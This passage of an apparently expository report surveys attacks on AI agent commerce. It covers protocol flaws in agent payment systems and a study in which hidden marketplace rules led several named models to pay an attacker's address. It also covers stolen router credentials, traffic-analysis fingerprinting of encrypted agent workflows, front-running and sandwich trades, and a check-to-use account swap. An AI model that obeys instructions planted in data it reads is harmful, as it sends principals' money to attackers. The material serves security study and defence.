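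Some payment software accepts a false payment account without any language model making the decision. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026), a preprint from Ariel University, reports 33 vulnerabilities in three systems for commerce between agents. One of these systems, CoralOS, can hire an agent from a remote server. It looks up which digital wallet to pay on that server and uses the result without checking who owns the wallet. When Louck ran this part of the software against a rogue server, it accepted the attacker's wallet. A genuine seller is entitled to name its own wallet, so the danger arises when the server belongs to someone other than the firm the buyer means to pay, or when an attacker has taken it over.

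CoralOS is a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler, and a better language model wouldn't help. Louck calls such attacks structural and reports a 100% success rate for those run live. That rate applies to attackers who already have the necessary position, such as control of the remote server, and doesn't measure how often attackers achieve that. Many of the other findings come from reading code, and Louck confirmed only one of the 14 for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on a running system. Antipov (2026) says in *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда*, a Russian news report, that Louck informed the three developers on 6 July and that the work had not yet been independently reviewed.

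Louck also tested an attack whose success did depend on the model. In 1,440 trials with eight models, a payment service's marketplace description contained a false rule requiring payment to the attacker's address. GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and Mistral followed it in 99–100% of trials, GPT-4o in 68% and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro never did. Louck attributes their resistance to alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as people intend. This doesn't explain why Llama, which the paper describes as non-aligned, complied much less often than GPT-4o. A model that resists one planted instruction may also follow another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which according to Antipov was the Gemini Pro model that never complied in Louck's trials, did pay in Zscaler's test.

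Signed payment records don't solve this problem, because a valid signature can prove who approved a purchase but not that the agent chose the product for its principal's reasons. AP2 requires signed records of what the user wants, what is in the basket and what the agent will pay. In *Poisoned Mandates*, Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera argue that AP2 and two competing protocols don't treat a merchant's product description as text that an attacker may have written. They put text into one description field and traced it through AP2's sample software from start to finish. An attacker would only need to be a registered merchant with an ordinary shop. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi and Zhu, 2026) also reports that AP2 is vulnerable to direct and indirect prompt injection.

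### Attempts and losses

The websites Zscaler described were real attempts to take money from agents. The researchers linked the operator to ten GitHub repositories, each of which led to a similar website, but they didn't show that any agent outside their own test had paid. The operator's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but these were larger than the sums the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier schemes. The site also showed human visitors the same payment options, so even a payment of the requested amount wouldn't have proved that an agent had made it.

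The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless states that the two campaigns caused financial losses. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated, and Zscaler's report doesn't support the claim of losses.

The lack of proven losses is weak evidence that there have been none, because small losses could easily go unnoticed. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the operators may have chosen sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' usual spending limits. A company that finds an unexplained $3 charge may never trace it to a web page.

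The evidence of actual theft is stronger for intermediaries. Fu and colleagues report that in March 2026 attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source router. These versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets from the computers they were installed on. One router in Liu and colleagues' sample stole cryptocurrency from the researchers using a private key they had planted. The key was enough to take the money, so the thief did not need to get an agent to make a payment.

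## Recognising a workflow from encrypted traffic

The rival who wants the same batch of machine parts can act first only by working out from encrypted traffic that a deposit is on its way. Researchers call this traffic analysis, and they call the pattern an activity leaves in the traffic its fingerprint. The technique is much older than AI agents. An observer can often tell which website someone is visiting over an encrypted connection by comparing the sizes and timing of the packets with recorded traffic from known sites.

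Most language model services send an answer piece by piece as the model generates it, which gives an observer extra information. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites work by Weiss and colleagues, who used the lengths of these pieces to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) notes that large providers have since begun to bundle and pad the pieces, which largely stops this kind of reconstruction. However, the rival only needs to recognise the task class, which doesn't require reconstructing the response.

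### What each observer sees

Dangol considers four kinds of observer. All of them are passive, which means that they record traffic without altering it.

| Observer | Example in the deposit workflow | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network observer | The manufacturer's internet provider | Addresses, time, size and direction of each message on its links | What each agent does, unless its name or address gives this away |
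| Relay | A gateway or message broker between two firms | The same details for the messages it forwards | Messages that take another route |
| Registry | The catalogue where the manufacturer's agent looks for a reviewer | The skills the client searches for and the agent it looks up | The messages that follow |
| Participant | The contract-review firm | Its own exchange with the manufacturer, including the contents | The manufacturer's dealings with the other specialists |

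The registry can identify the workflow most easily, because the client's searches name the skills it wants. In Dangol's simulations, an observer with access to what the registry sees identified the task class every time, a result he calls tautological. However, the registry gets no information when a client fetches the Agent Cards directly. Observers can also pool their data. If the screening firm and the contract reviewer compared their logs, they would know two of the three steps before the payment.

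The network observer has the least information. Dangol gives it only opaque identifiers for the endpoints, which don't reveal what each agent does, and most of his tests measure how much it can still infer.

### From packets to a task class

The observer first collects recordings of past workflows, each labelled with its task class. It could produce these itself by hiring the same public agents for similar jobs, or it could watch one company for months and match the traffic with purchases that later become known. In the experiments below, the researchers knew the labels because they had run the workflows themselves, so the results don't show how hard it would be to label a stranger's traffic.

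The observer then has to separate each workflow from all other traffic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the observer can do this correctly, and Zhang and colleagues assume that a user talks to only one agent at a time. Both assumptions make the observer's task easier. If the manufacturer's agent were handling twenty purchases at once, their messages would overlap and be harder to separate.

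A single recording of the deposit workflow might begin like this, with invented figures:

| Seconds from start | Remote address | Direction | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | A | Out | 1,900 |
| 1.2 | A | In | 700 |
| 1.5 | B | Out | 48,000 |
| 9.8 | B | In | 6,200 |
| 10.1 | C | Out | 1,100 |

The observer reduces each recording to a fixed list of numbers called features. Here the features could include the number of addresses (three), the largest outgoing message (48,000 bytes) and the longest silence (about eight seconds, while B reads the contract). Other features describe the order of events, such as a short exchange followed by a long document.

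A classifier is a program that learns from the labelled examples which features go with which task class. Pouryousef and colleagues mostly use a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the largest outgoing message exceeded 40,000 bytes. For a new workflow, the observer computes the same features and the classifier predicts the most likely class. To measure accuracy, researchers hold back some labelled workflows during training and calculate the share that the classifier gets right. With nine equally common classes, random guessing would have an accuracy of one in nine, or about 0.11.

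These clues overlap heavily. Dangol tested them one at a time on six classes of constructed workflow, using message times and sizes measured over a working A2A connection. Random guessing would have given an accuracy of 0.17. Endpoint identifiers alone gave 1.00, timing alone 0.84, data volume alone 0.68, and the sequence and number of messages alone 0.45. Removing any one kind of clue from the full set lowered accuracy by at most 0.06, because the remaining clues were still enough to identify the class. The workflows in this test were tidier than real ones, so the overlap between clues is more informative than the scores.

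### The A2A-MetaTrace corpus

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of risks, had already suggested that the relative lengths of several agents' responses could reveal what sort of decision they were making. To measure this leakage, Dangol built A2A-MetaTrace, the 270 recorded workflows that he also compared with microservices. He ran the official sample agents unmodified, each on its own server, using OpenAI and Gemini models. An orchestrator combined the agents into nine classes of workflow, each with three compositions (particular combinations of agents), giving an average of ten recordings per composition.

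The software, protocol messages and model responses in the corpus are therefore genuine, which makes it more realistic than a simulation. But it comes from a testbed where no company was doing business through the agents, and Dangol chose the combinations and labels himself.

An observer who saw only metadata identified the right class in 67% of cases, six times the rate for random guessing. Dangol deliberately left the classifier untuned, so a more determined observer might do better. A network observer usually can't see every fragment of a streamed answer, so he also tested the classifier with each streamed answer treated as a single message. This cut the average workflow from 376 messages to 11, but accuracy only fell from 68% to 67%. Length explains some of the result, since a classifier given only each workflow's length scored 31%.

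Endpoint identifiers helped little in this corpus because all the agents sat behind one orchestrator. In the deposit workflow, three separate firms run the specialists, so the endpoint addresses would probably reveal more. In this respect, the 0.67 result may understate what an observer could learn from traffic between companies.

In another respect, the test is too easy. Every workflow in the corpus belongs to one of the nine classes, and the classes are about equally common. Suppose instead that only 1% of the workflows a rival watches are deposits. If the classifier catches 67% of deposits and spreads its errors evenly over the other classes, it will mistake about 4% of the other workflows for deposits. Out of 10,000 workflows, it would correctly flag 67 deposits and wrongly flag about 400 others, so only about one flag in seven would be right. The rival could reduce the false flags by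 acting only on the clearest cases, but would miss more deposits.

### Recognising the workflow before it ends

For an attack on workflow integrity, what matters is how accurately the attacker can identify the workflow at the last moment when they can still act. A rival who identifies the deposit workflow perfectly after the deposit has been paid learns something about the manufacturer but can no longer get the parts. A rougher guess while the contract is still under review may be more useful.

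In the A2A-MetaTrace corpus, predictions from the first 30% of a workflow's traffic had an accuracy of 0.37, more than three times that of random guessing. With the first 40%, accuracy reached 0.67, the same as with all the traffic.

Dangol doesn't explain the jump in accuracy between three-tenths and four-tenths. With about 11 observations per workflow, a single distinctive response may account for it. His comparison with microservices, which used a somewhat different set of features, gave 0.37 for agents after the first tenth, so accuracy may rise in steps as each agent answers. In his simulated workflows, where timing is cleaner, the first tenth gave 0.70, but he trusts the corpus more where the two disagree.

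These fractions are harder to apply in a live attack than in a study, because a researcher can mark off the first four-tenths of a finished recording, while a live observer doesn't know how long the workflow will last. The observer would have to decide after each message whether it had seen enough. The fraction is also a poor guide to the time left before the external action, which depends on how long the remaining steps take and where the action falls among them.

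### Recurring workflows and new ones

The classifier's success depends on having seen the same workflow before. When Dangol tested it on identifying the exact composition out of all 27, it was right in 68% of cases, about the same as when it only had to choose among the nine classes. This suggests that it first recognises a particular combination of agents and then assigns the class that combination belongs to.

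He tested this by leaving one composition at a time out of the training data. The classifier was still trained on the other two compositions of the same class, so it could in principle have learned what they had in common. Accuracy fell to 0.18, close to the 0.11 expected from guessing. In seven of the nine classes, the classifier identified no workflows correctly.

Suppose a rival has labelled recordings of the manufacturer screening a supplier, having the contract reviewed and then paying. The rival can probably recognise the next purchase that follows this routine. If the manufacturer's agent adds a credit check and skips the contract review, the rival may not realise that a payment is coming. This is why Dangol limits his claim to recurring workflows.

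Routine purchasing remains exposed, but the limit makes the attack harder, because the rival needs labelled examples of the routine it hopes to exploit and has to collect new ones whenever the routine changes. The method is least likely to recognise a one-off acquisition or an unusual contract, which may matter far more to a company than a routine order of parts.

A better classifier may still be possible. The program in this test learned from only two other compositions, so it had little basis for generalising about payment workflows. Training on dozens of variants might help, but nobody has tested this on A2A traffic.

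Dangol also tested whether the leak was specific to A2A by recording 200 workflows over MCP. All the traffic went to one server address, so endpoint identifiers couldn't distinguish the workflows. The classifier still identified the correct class out of five 99% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The workflows were synthetic, and each class was a fixed sequence of tool calls. The result shows that timing, size and order can reveal a repeated script over MCP, but it doesn't estimate accuracy on real MCP traffic.

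### Evidence from two other teams

Zhang and colleagues studied the connection between a user and an agent on a commercial service. They built AgentPrint to identify which of 50 popular GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) a person is using. They had automated browsers send each GPT about 150 different prompts and kept 7,311 recordings of the traffic. They divided each recording into 1,800 equal time slices, counted the packets and bytes travelling each way in every slice, and trained a neural network on the counts.

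AgentPrint reached an F1 score of 0.87 when the observer saw traffic with ChatGPT and with the other websites that the browser contacted during the conversation. The score was 0.82 when the observer saw only the traffic with ChatGPT. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the program's identifications that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

The recordings show why agents that use tools are easy to recognise. When a GPT generated an image, for instance, its traffic consisted of a short text description, a wait and then a large burst of data. GPTs that only returned text had more similar traffic, and the classifier confused them more often. In the deposit workflow, a contract reviewer that returns a short opinion might therefore be harder to recognise than an agent that calls several outside services.

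Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in which the user might be talking to an agent outside the 50. The score fell only slightly, to 0.85. But the test included just 428 recordings of unfamiliar agents, whereas on a real network unfamiliar traffic could greatly outnumber the traffic of interest. The researchers also wrote prompts to trigger each GPT's special functions and discarded short text-only conversations, which probably made the GPTs easier to tell apart.

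Pouryousef and colleagues come closer to Dangol's question. Most of their benchmark is 60,000 exchanges between a user and a language model, from which a classifier could identify the model with 97.7% accuracy. The rest is recordings of teams of two to five agents working on ten categories of task, including bargaining, contract analysis and software repair. They report 2,838 team recordings in the abstract but 3,970 in the methods section.

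Here the observer saw only the traffic between the agents and their shared language model, not the messages between agents or any addresses. It still identified the task category with about 85% accuracy when all the agents could talk to one another and 86% when a central planner coordinated them, compared with 10% for random guessing. The figure in the abstract is higher, at up to 90.7%. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 66.5% in the first arrangement and 78% in the second.

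The researchers tested the classifier on tasks it had never seen, but it had seen others from the same category, and the new tasks still went to a team organised in the same way. The result therefore doesn't contradict the failure on new workflows in A2A-MetaTrace. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained the classifier on one way of organising the team and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, which is still far better than guessing. An observer may therefore sometimes recognise a familiar kind of task even when the team is organised in an unfamiliar way.

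However, the categories may have been unusually easy to separate. Several came from different existing test collections, so a medical question and a software fault would differ greatly in the amount of text the agents had to read. Removing all the features that measured sizes and volumes lowered accuracy to 54% and 59%. These lower figures are better evidence that the course of the work itself produces a recognisable traffic pattern.

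| Study | Connection observed | What the classifier had to name | Result | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangol, A2A-MetaTrace | Between agents | One of 9 workflow classes | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Dangol, MCP check | Agent to tool server | One of 5 synthetic classes | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Zhang and colleagues | User to agent | One of 50 GPTs | 0.87 (F1) | About 0.02 |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Agent to language model | One of 10 task categories | 0.85–0.86 | 0.10 |

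The two other teams used their own data and methods, so their results independently support the general claim that encrypted traffic reveals what agents are doing. Neither team recorded messages between agents of different firms or reproduced the 0.67. They also didn't measure how accuracy grows as a workflow unfolds, which is the part of Dangol's result that matters most for acting first. In the benchmark, the amount of data the agents sent at the start was among the ten most useful features in both arrangements, which hints that early traffic is informative. Pouryousef and colleagues ran every agent on one small model on their own server, so their accuracy may not carry over to commercial services.

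### Who is in a position to watch

To find out who could observe agent traffic in practice, Dangol looked up which company's network hosted each of the 1,424 remotely reachable endpoints in the public MCP registry. Cloudflare, which receives and filters incoming traffic for many websites, did so for 42% of the endpoints. Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together accounted for 75%, and the ten largest providers for 92%.

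A provider in this position sees requests to the servers it hosts or protects, but not the same client's requests to servers elsewhere. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of the three specialists in the deposit workflow independently has a 42% chance of being behind Cloudflare. There is then about an 80% chance that at least one of them is, but only a 7% chance that all three are. Cloudflare would often see only part of the workflow. Since the classifier needs a familiar sequence, seeing one step may not be enough.

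Dangol acknowledges that hosting concentration does not reveal the whole communication graph, but argues that a company in front of 42% of endpoints would see a large fraction of all connections. His crawl can't establish this because it counted servers, not traffic, and a few busy servers may receive more requests than a thousand idle ones. He also describes the registry as a snapshot of a fast-changing and partly experimental ecosystem.

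The share depends heavily on which servers are counted. In a second measurement, *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 179 endpoints from two registries and found that Cloudflare hosted 85.5% of those it could reach. Much of this concentration is not specific to agents. In *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), which studied 1.4 million address records for ordinary websites, Cloudflare accounted for 40.0% and the top three providers for 59.2%.

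If the TLS connection ends at a provider's servers, the provider needs a classifier only when the agents add a layer of encryption that the provider can't remove, such as MLS. Neither measurement suggests that any hosting company uses its position to interfere with its customers' deals.

The manufacturer's own internet provider is better placed to see the whole sequence, because every request leaves through the provider's network, wherever the specialists' servers are. If the manufacturer's agent runs in a rented data centre, the data centre's operator can see the same sequence. A competing buyer of machine parts normally has no access to either network. It would have to break into one of these companies, pay someone inside, or run a relay that carries the agent's messages.

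## Acting before the workflow completes

A rival who has recognised the manufacturer's deposit workflow still has to beat the manufacturer to the parts. Pre-emption means taking a competing action before a pending workflow completes. Financial traders call it front-running. It requires four things:

- an early signal that a particular action is coming;
- a contested resource, which one party can take only at another's expense;
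- the means to act, such as money and an account with the seller;
- enough time to act before the victim does.

Most evidence of pre-emption comes from cryptocurrency trading, where all four conditions often hold and the public record lets researchers count the results.

### Front-running on decentralised exchanges

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly and extend in batches of transactions called blocks. A new transaction usually waits in a queue that anyone can read. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, senders offer fees, and whoever assembles the next block has an incentive to put the transactions with the highest fees first. A decentralised exchange is a program on a blockchain that swaps one currency for another. Someone who sees a pending order there can submit a competing order with a higher fee and trade first.

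*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder et al., 2019) records how trading bots compete in this way. In November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. Whoever first bought the token at the ordinary price and sold it to this buyer stood to gain about $267. Two bots submitted 85 rival bids in less than 14 seconds, raising their fees each time. The winning bid came after about five seconds, at more than five times the opening fee rate. The winner paid about $5 in fees, and the loser paid less for its failed attempt.

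Daian and colleagues estimate that the bots made more than $6 million from such opportunities. This is a lower bound, and it covers only arbitrage, in which a bot profits from orders or exchanges whose prices don't match. A sandwich trade instead exploits the price change that the victim's own order causes. The attacker buys just before the victim and sells just afterwards.

Many exchanges hold a pool of two currencies and set the price by a fixed rule. In the commonest design, which Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2020) analyse in *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges*, the product of the two amounts stays constant, apart from fees:

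*x* × *y* = *k*

Each purchase of tokens leaves fewer tokens and more dollars in the pool, so the next token costs more.

Suppose a pool holds $1,000,000 and 1,000 tokens, and a buyer submits an order to spend $100,000. If nobody else trades, the pool ends up with $1,100,000 and 909.09 tokens, and the buyer receives 90.91. Since the price may move while the order waits, the buyer agrees to accept up to 5% fewer tokens, which means at least 86.36. An attacker reads the order in the queue and places one trade before it and one after it.

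| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000.00 | |
| Attacker spends $25,000 | 1,025,000 | 975.61 | Attacker receives 24.39 tokens |
| Buyer spends $100,000 | 1,125,000 | 888.89 | Buyer receives 86.72 tokens |
| Attacker sells 24.39 tokens | 1,094,955 | 913.28 | Attacker receives $30,045 |

The attacker makes about $5,000 before costs, and the buyer gets 4.19 fewer tokens than without the attack. An exchange fee of 0.3% per trade would reduce the profit by a little under $200, and the attacker would also have to pay for its place in the block.

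The buyer's tolerance limits the attack. If the attacker spent more than about $27,200 on its first trade, the buyer would be due fewer than 86.36 tokens and the exchange would cancel the order. The attacker would then hold tokens whose price the buyer's purchase had not raised. A tighter tolerance reduces what the attacker can take, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it also makes orders more likely to fail when trading is heavy.

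According to *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025), about 90% of new, sellable tokens with at least 100 trades had been through at least one sandwich trade.

### Trades that cross between blockchains

AI agents that trade on blockchains use the same queues. Alqithami (2026) concludes in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that these agents must treat public queues as adversarial. Observers can detect a trade that spans two blockchains even before it joins the queue where it will execute.

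To trade on a second blockchain, an agent may first send its funds there through a bridge, a service that connects the two. The transfer is visible on the first chain before the funds reach the second. Ye, Xu and Wu (2026), in *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, argue that an attacker can infer from the transfer what the agent will buy on arrival, and buy it first. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from inserting or reordering transactions.) They write the attacker's expected profit as

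π = *x* · E[Δ*p* | transfer seen] − *c*

where *x* is the amount the attacker buys, E[Δ*p* | transfer seen] is the price rise it expects after seeing the transfer, and *c* is the cost of getting into position. The attacker has as long as the bridge takes.

Only part of this analysis rests on observed trading.

| Result | Basis |
|---|---|
| Prices differ by 0.044% on average between Ethereum and Arbitrum, and by 0.013% between Arbitrum and Base | Measured in 23,000 trades |
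| Arbitrage through a bridge takes 242 seconds on average, against 9 seconds for traders who already hold funds on both chains | Measured in earlier work by Öz and colleagues |
| An attacker profits by acting on a visible transfer | The formula above, with no observed attacks |
| An attacker predicts the time and route of a perfectly regular agent's next trade in 100% of cases | Simulated |

The perfect score follows from how Ye and colleagues built the simulation. Their agent made a trade of the same size by the same route about every ten periods, and the attacker had seen its last 20 trades. Moderate randomness in the agent's behaviour lowered the score to 54%. The measured trades don't show whether real AI agents are this regular, because the data doesn't distinguish agents from other traders.

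Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that attackers use the bridge delay in *The Walls Have Ears*. They examined 4.8 million transfers over two bridges, Symbiosis and deBridge, from late 2022 to April 2026. For each transfer that led to a suitable trade, they looked for someone who had traded in the same direction while the transfer was under way, then reversed that position soon after the victim's trade went through. They found 19,390 candidate pairs of trades, with a combined profit of $558,069, or about $29 per pair. The largest single profit was $37,103.

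Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of these pairs are probably coincidences. The rates of profit clustered roughly evenly around zero, which might reflect many unrelated trades in the sample or real attacks that failed because somebody else moved the price. Ye and colleagues attribute a much larger figure to this study, $5.27 million in two months, but the version with data to April 2026 doesn't support it.

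In one case on Ethereum, an attacker who apparently knew of the transfer bought seven blocks before the victim's trade and made 21.4% on its stake. An ordinary sandwich bot that attacked the same trade made 0.8%. Buying earlier is riskier, though, because other people's trades can move the price before the victim trades. The attackers in the sample tended to buy near the middle of the waiting period, and Li and colleagues suggest that they delayed to reduce this risk.

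In all these cases, the attacker can read the pending trade. From the bridge's public message, an attacker can read or work out the pool, the direction, the amount and the lowest acceptable return. These markets therefore show that people will pre-empt a pending action when doing so is profitable, but not that they could learn enough from an encrypted workflow to do so.

### A game with limited interventions

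An attacker watching encrypted agent traffic has only a classifier's prediction about each workflow, and may see far more workflows than it can act on. Dangol models the attacker's choice as a game with *N* workflows in progress, where pre-empting workflow *w* is worth *v*(*w*). After seeing the first fraction *f* of every workflow's traffic, the attacker picks *B* workflows to act on. Its score *J* is the total value of those workflows.

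The capture ratio is the share of a perfectly informed attacker's advantage over random choice that an attacker gains from metadata alone. Dangol writes it as κ:

κ = (*J*<sub>metadata</sub> − *J*<sub>random</sub>) / (*J*<sub>perfect</sub> − *J*<sub>random</sub>)

A ratio of 0 means the attacker did no better with the metadata than by picking at random, and a ratio of 1 means the attacker did as well as if it had known every value in advance. The ratio can fall below 0 if the metadata misleads the attacker.

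In the simplest version, every workflow in one task class is worth 1 and every other workflow is worth nothing. The attacker can make exactly as many interventions as there are targets. Let *p* be the share of all workflows that are targets, and let precision be the share of the attacker's picks that are targets. The attacker with metadata then scores *B* × precision. Random picks score *B* × *p* on average, and a perfectly informed attacker scores *B*. Substituting these into the definition gives

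κ = (*B* × precision − *B* × *p*) / (*B* − *B* × *p*) = (precision − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose a rival can see 270 workflows, of which 30 are deposits, and has the money for 30 competing actions. Picking at random, it would hit 3.3 deposits on average. Using metadata, it hits 20. Its precision is 20/30, or 0.667, and *p* is 30/270, or 0.111. The capture ratio is therefore 0.556/0.889, or 0.625, which means the rival gained 16.7 of the 26.7 hits possible beyond random choice.

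The formula also holds if the rival can take fewer than 30 actions, because a perfectly informed attacker could still use every action on a deposit. With more than 30, even that attacker would run out of deposits, so the formula would no longer apply.

The formula doesn't include overall accuracy, so an attacker could misjudge most of the 270 workflows and still have a high capture ratio if the 30 it is most confident about are mostly deposits. An attacker with better overall accuracy might do worse if its errors fell among its top 30. Overall accuracy is therefore an incomplete measure of the danger to a company's workflows.

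On the A2A-MetaTrace corpus, Dangol's recorded workflows from sample agents, the capture ratio was 0.41 when the attacker decided after the first fifth of each workflow and 0.63 when it decided after the whole workflow. Both figures are averages across target classes. In the example above, they would correspond to about 14 and 20 hits out of 30. The figure for the first fifth is more relevant to pre-emption.

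These ratios probably overstate how well a real attacker would do. The game lets the attacker see the opening of all 270 workflows before it chooses, but real workflows begin at different times. A rival would have to decide on a deposit at ten o'clock without knowing whether a better target would appear at eleven.

The game also has no penalty for a wrong pick beyond the use of one intervention. With 14 hits and 16 misses, the rival loses money unless an average hit earns more than 1.14 times what an average miss costs. A bot that can cancel trades cheaply may meet this threshold easily. A company that sends a non-refundable deposit for machine parts it doesn't need could lose more on one miss than it gains from several hits.

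### Value that the traffic doesn't reveal

Giving every target the same value also makes the rival's task easier. If some deposits secure scarce parts and others secure parts that any supplier has in stock, the rival needs to tell them apart. Dangol's second result concerns this problem. He splits the value of a workflow into two parts:

*v*(*w*) = α*μ*<sub>*c*</sub> + (1 − α)*ε*<sub>*w*</sub>

Here *μ*<sub>*c*</sub> is the average value of workflows in task class *c*, *ε*<sub>*w*</sub> is whatever makes this particular workflow more or less valuable, and α sets how much the class matters. Dangol assumes that *ε*<sub>*w*</sub> is unrelated to the visible traffic.

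Under this assumption, the attacker's best strategy is to rank workflows by the likely value of their class, and it picks the same workflows for any α above zero. Its expected gain over random choice is proportional to α, because the individual part of the value averages out. If class determines half the value, the attacker gains half as much from the metadata as it would if class determined the whole value. If α is zero, even recognising every deposit perfectly doesn't help the attacker choose which to pre-empt.

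In Dangol's simulation, the capture ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.01 as α went from 1 to 0. The neat division is an idealisation, because the size of the traffic could also reveal something about value within a class. For instance, a long contract may go with a large order.

Competing attackers reduce each other's gains further. Ten observers can all learn that a deposit is coming, but only one can take the parts. When Dangol simulated several attackers who shared the same signal and split the value of any workflow they all chose, each one's gain fell roughly in proportion to the number of attackers.

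Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated sandwich trades, where attackers outbid one another for position. In their example, the victim exchanged 20 ether, and the order waited ten seconds in the queue.

| Attackers | Share of a lone attacker's profit left to each, if they split it evenly | Share left in Zhou and colleagues' simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 49.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 18.6% |
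| 10 | 10% | 8.5% |

The simulated shares are slightly below an even split, as expected if the attackers also spend money outbidding one another. Real competition has sometimes been weaker. The bots that Daian and colleagues observed faced no rival for most opportunities, and the median winner kept 65% of the revenue after fees.

Competition between attackers doesn't help the victim. If five rivals race for the manufacturer's parts, each has a smaller chance of getting them, but the manufacturer loses them whichever rival wins. The loss may even be more likely, since five rivals are more likely than one to include somebody fast enough to act before the workflow completes.

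### A live race in a testbed

The capture ratio measures how well an attacker chooses its targets, but not whether it reaches them in time. Dangol tested the latter with a race between working programs. The victim repeatedly ran a two-step workflow using the official A2A software. It first contacted a worker agent, whose streamed reply differed in size and timing for each type of workflow. It then requested a scarce slot from another agent, which gave the slot to whoever asked first.

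The attacker saw only the metadata from the start of the first step. It predicted the type of workflow and sent its own request, trying to get it in before the victim's. Dangol ran three scenarios, 100 rounds each, over HTTPS, the encrypted web connection that A2A normally uses.

| Scenario | What the attacker had to predict | Share of high-value workflows captured | Share captured without metadata |
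|---|---|---|---|
| Resource race | Whether the workflow was valuable enough to spend a limited intervention on | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Discovery poisoning | Which capability the workflow would act on | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Bid pre-emption | Which item the workflow would bid for | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The attacker's advantage came from prediction, not just speed. When Dangol disguised the size and timing of the opening traffic, the attacker could still enter the race but did little better than without metadata. The test therefore shows that a program can recognise a workflow from encrypted traffic and act on it before the workflow finishes.

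The experiment doesn't show how often this would work elsewhere. Dangol designed the worker agent's replies to differ by type, and the attacker predicted them almost perfectly. On the more realistic A2A-MetaTrace corpus, the classifier identified only 67% of workflows even after seeing all the traffic. Nobody has tested the race with predictions that unreliable. An attacker that chose the wrong item a third of the time would lose those rounds no matter how fast it was.

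The scarce slot in the test is also artificial. It went to the first request, the attacker was entitled to ask for it, and taking it was free. Real sellers may require a deposit, check who the buyer is or prefer an existing customer. Dangol calls the test a running exploit, not a field measurement, and names a trial against deployed agent traffic as the next step.

### What the rival could take

The deposit workflow seems to meet all four conditions. The contacts with the screening agent and the contract reviewer are an early signal. The supplier will reserve the batch for the first buyer whose deposit arrives, so the batch is contested. A competing manufacturer may have €80,000 and an account with the same supplier. The payment doesn't leave until both checks finish, which could give the rival several seconds or more to act.

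But even with a perfect classifier, the rival would learn only that the manufacturer is probably about to make a deposit, not the supplier, the parts or the price. A trader watching a public blockchain can read all the equivalent details, so they can profitably sandwich an order they knew nothing about a second earlier. The rival has to know most of the deal already. It might know, for example, that only one supplier has these parts and that the manufacturer has been asking about them.

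A rival with this much knowledge could pay the deposit now, so watching the traffic helps only if the rival has a reason to wait. Perhaps it isn't sure that it needs the parts and would rather not commit €80,000 until it has to. It could then use the metadata to judge when waiting had become risky. The signal would then be worth roughly as much to the rival as the delay, which may be much less than the value of the parts.

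The rival also can't get its money back as quickly as a sandwich trader can. The attacker in the pool example sold its tokens moments after buying them, but a firm that pre-empts the manufacturer ends up with a batch of machine parts. The parts are useful to a competitor that needs them or wants to delay the manufacturer's production, but almost no one else would want them.

For many payments, such as rent, salaries and overdue invoices, an outsider has nothing to take. The same is true of a pending refund, unless the outsider can redirect it, which would require a different attack. Ye and colleagues report that by early 2026 AI agents had completed more than 140 million blockchain payments totalling $43 million. They don't give a source, but if the figures are right, the average payment was about 31 cents, and few payments that small can be worth an outsider's effort to act before they complete.

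The danger is greatest where one workflow's success leaves less for everyone else and the prize is easy to resell or use. Examples include the last seats at a popular concert, a valuable internet domain name and a large purchase of a thinly traded asset. The danger also depends on how the prize is allocated. In an auction that closes at a fixed time and sells to the highest bidder, bidding first gives no advantage, although knowing that a competitor is about to bid might still help. Similarly, if the supplier gave each interested buyer until Friday to make an offer, the rival would gain nothing by paying its deposit a few seconds before the manufacturer.

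## The gap between checking and acting

The check-to-use gap is the time between an agent's check of a fact and the action that relies on it. During this gap, an attacker can change a fact that the manufacturer's agent has checked, then let the payment go ahead. By contrast, a rival who gets in before the manufacturer's deposit takes the parts but leaves the checked facts unchanged. In computer security, the weakness created by the gap is called TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use".

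Suppose the manufacturer keeps its suppliers' bank details in a database, and the settlement agent looks up the account there when it pays. Suppose also that an attacker has stolen the login the supplier uses to update its details.

| Time | Event | Account in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05:10 | The manufacturer's agent confirms that the contract and the database show the same account | The supplier's |
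| 10:05:18 | The attacker logs in and replaces the account number | The attacker's |
| 10:05:25 | The settlement agent looks up the supplier and pays | The attacker's |

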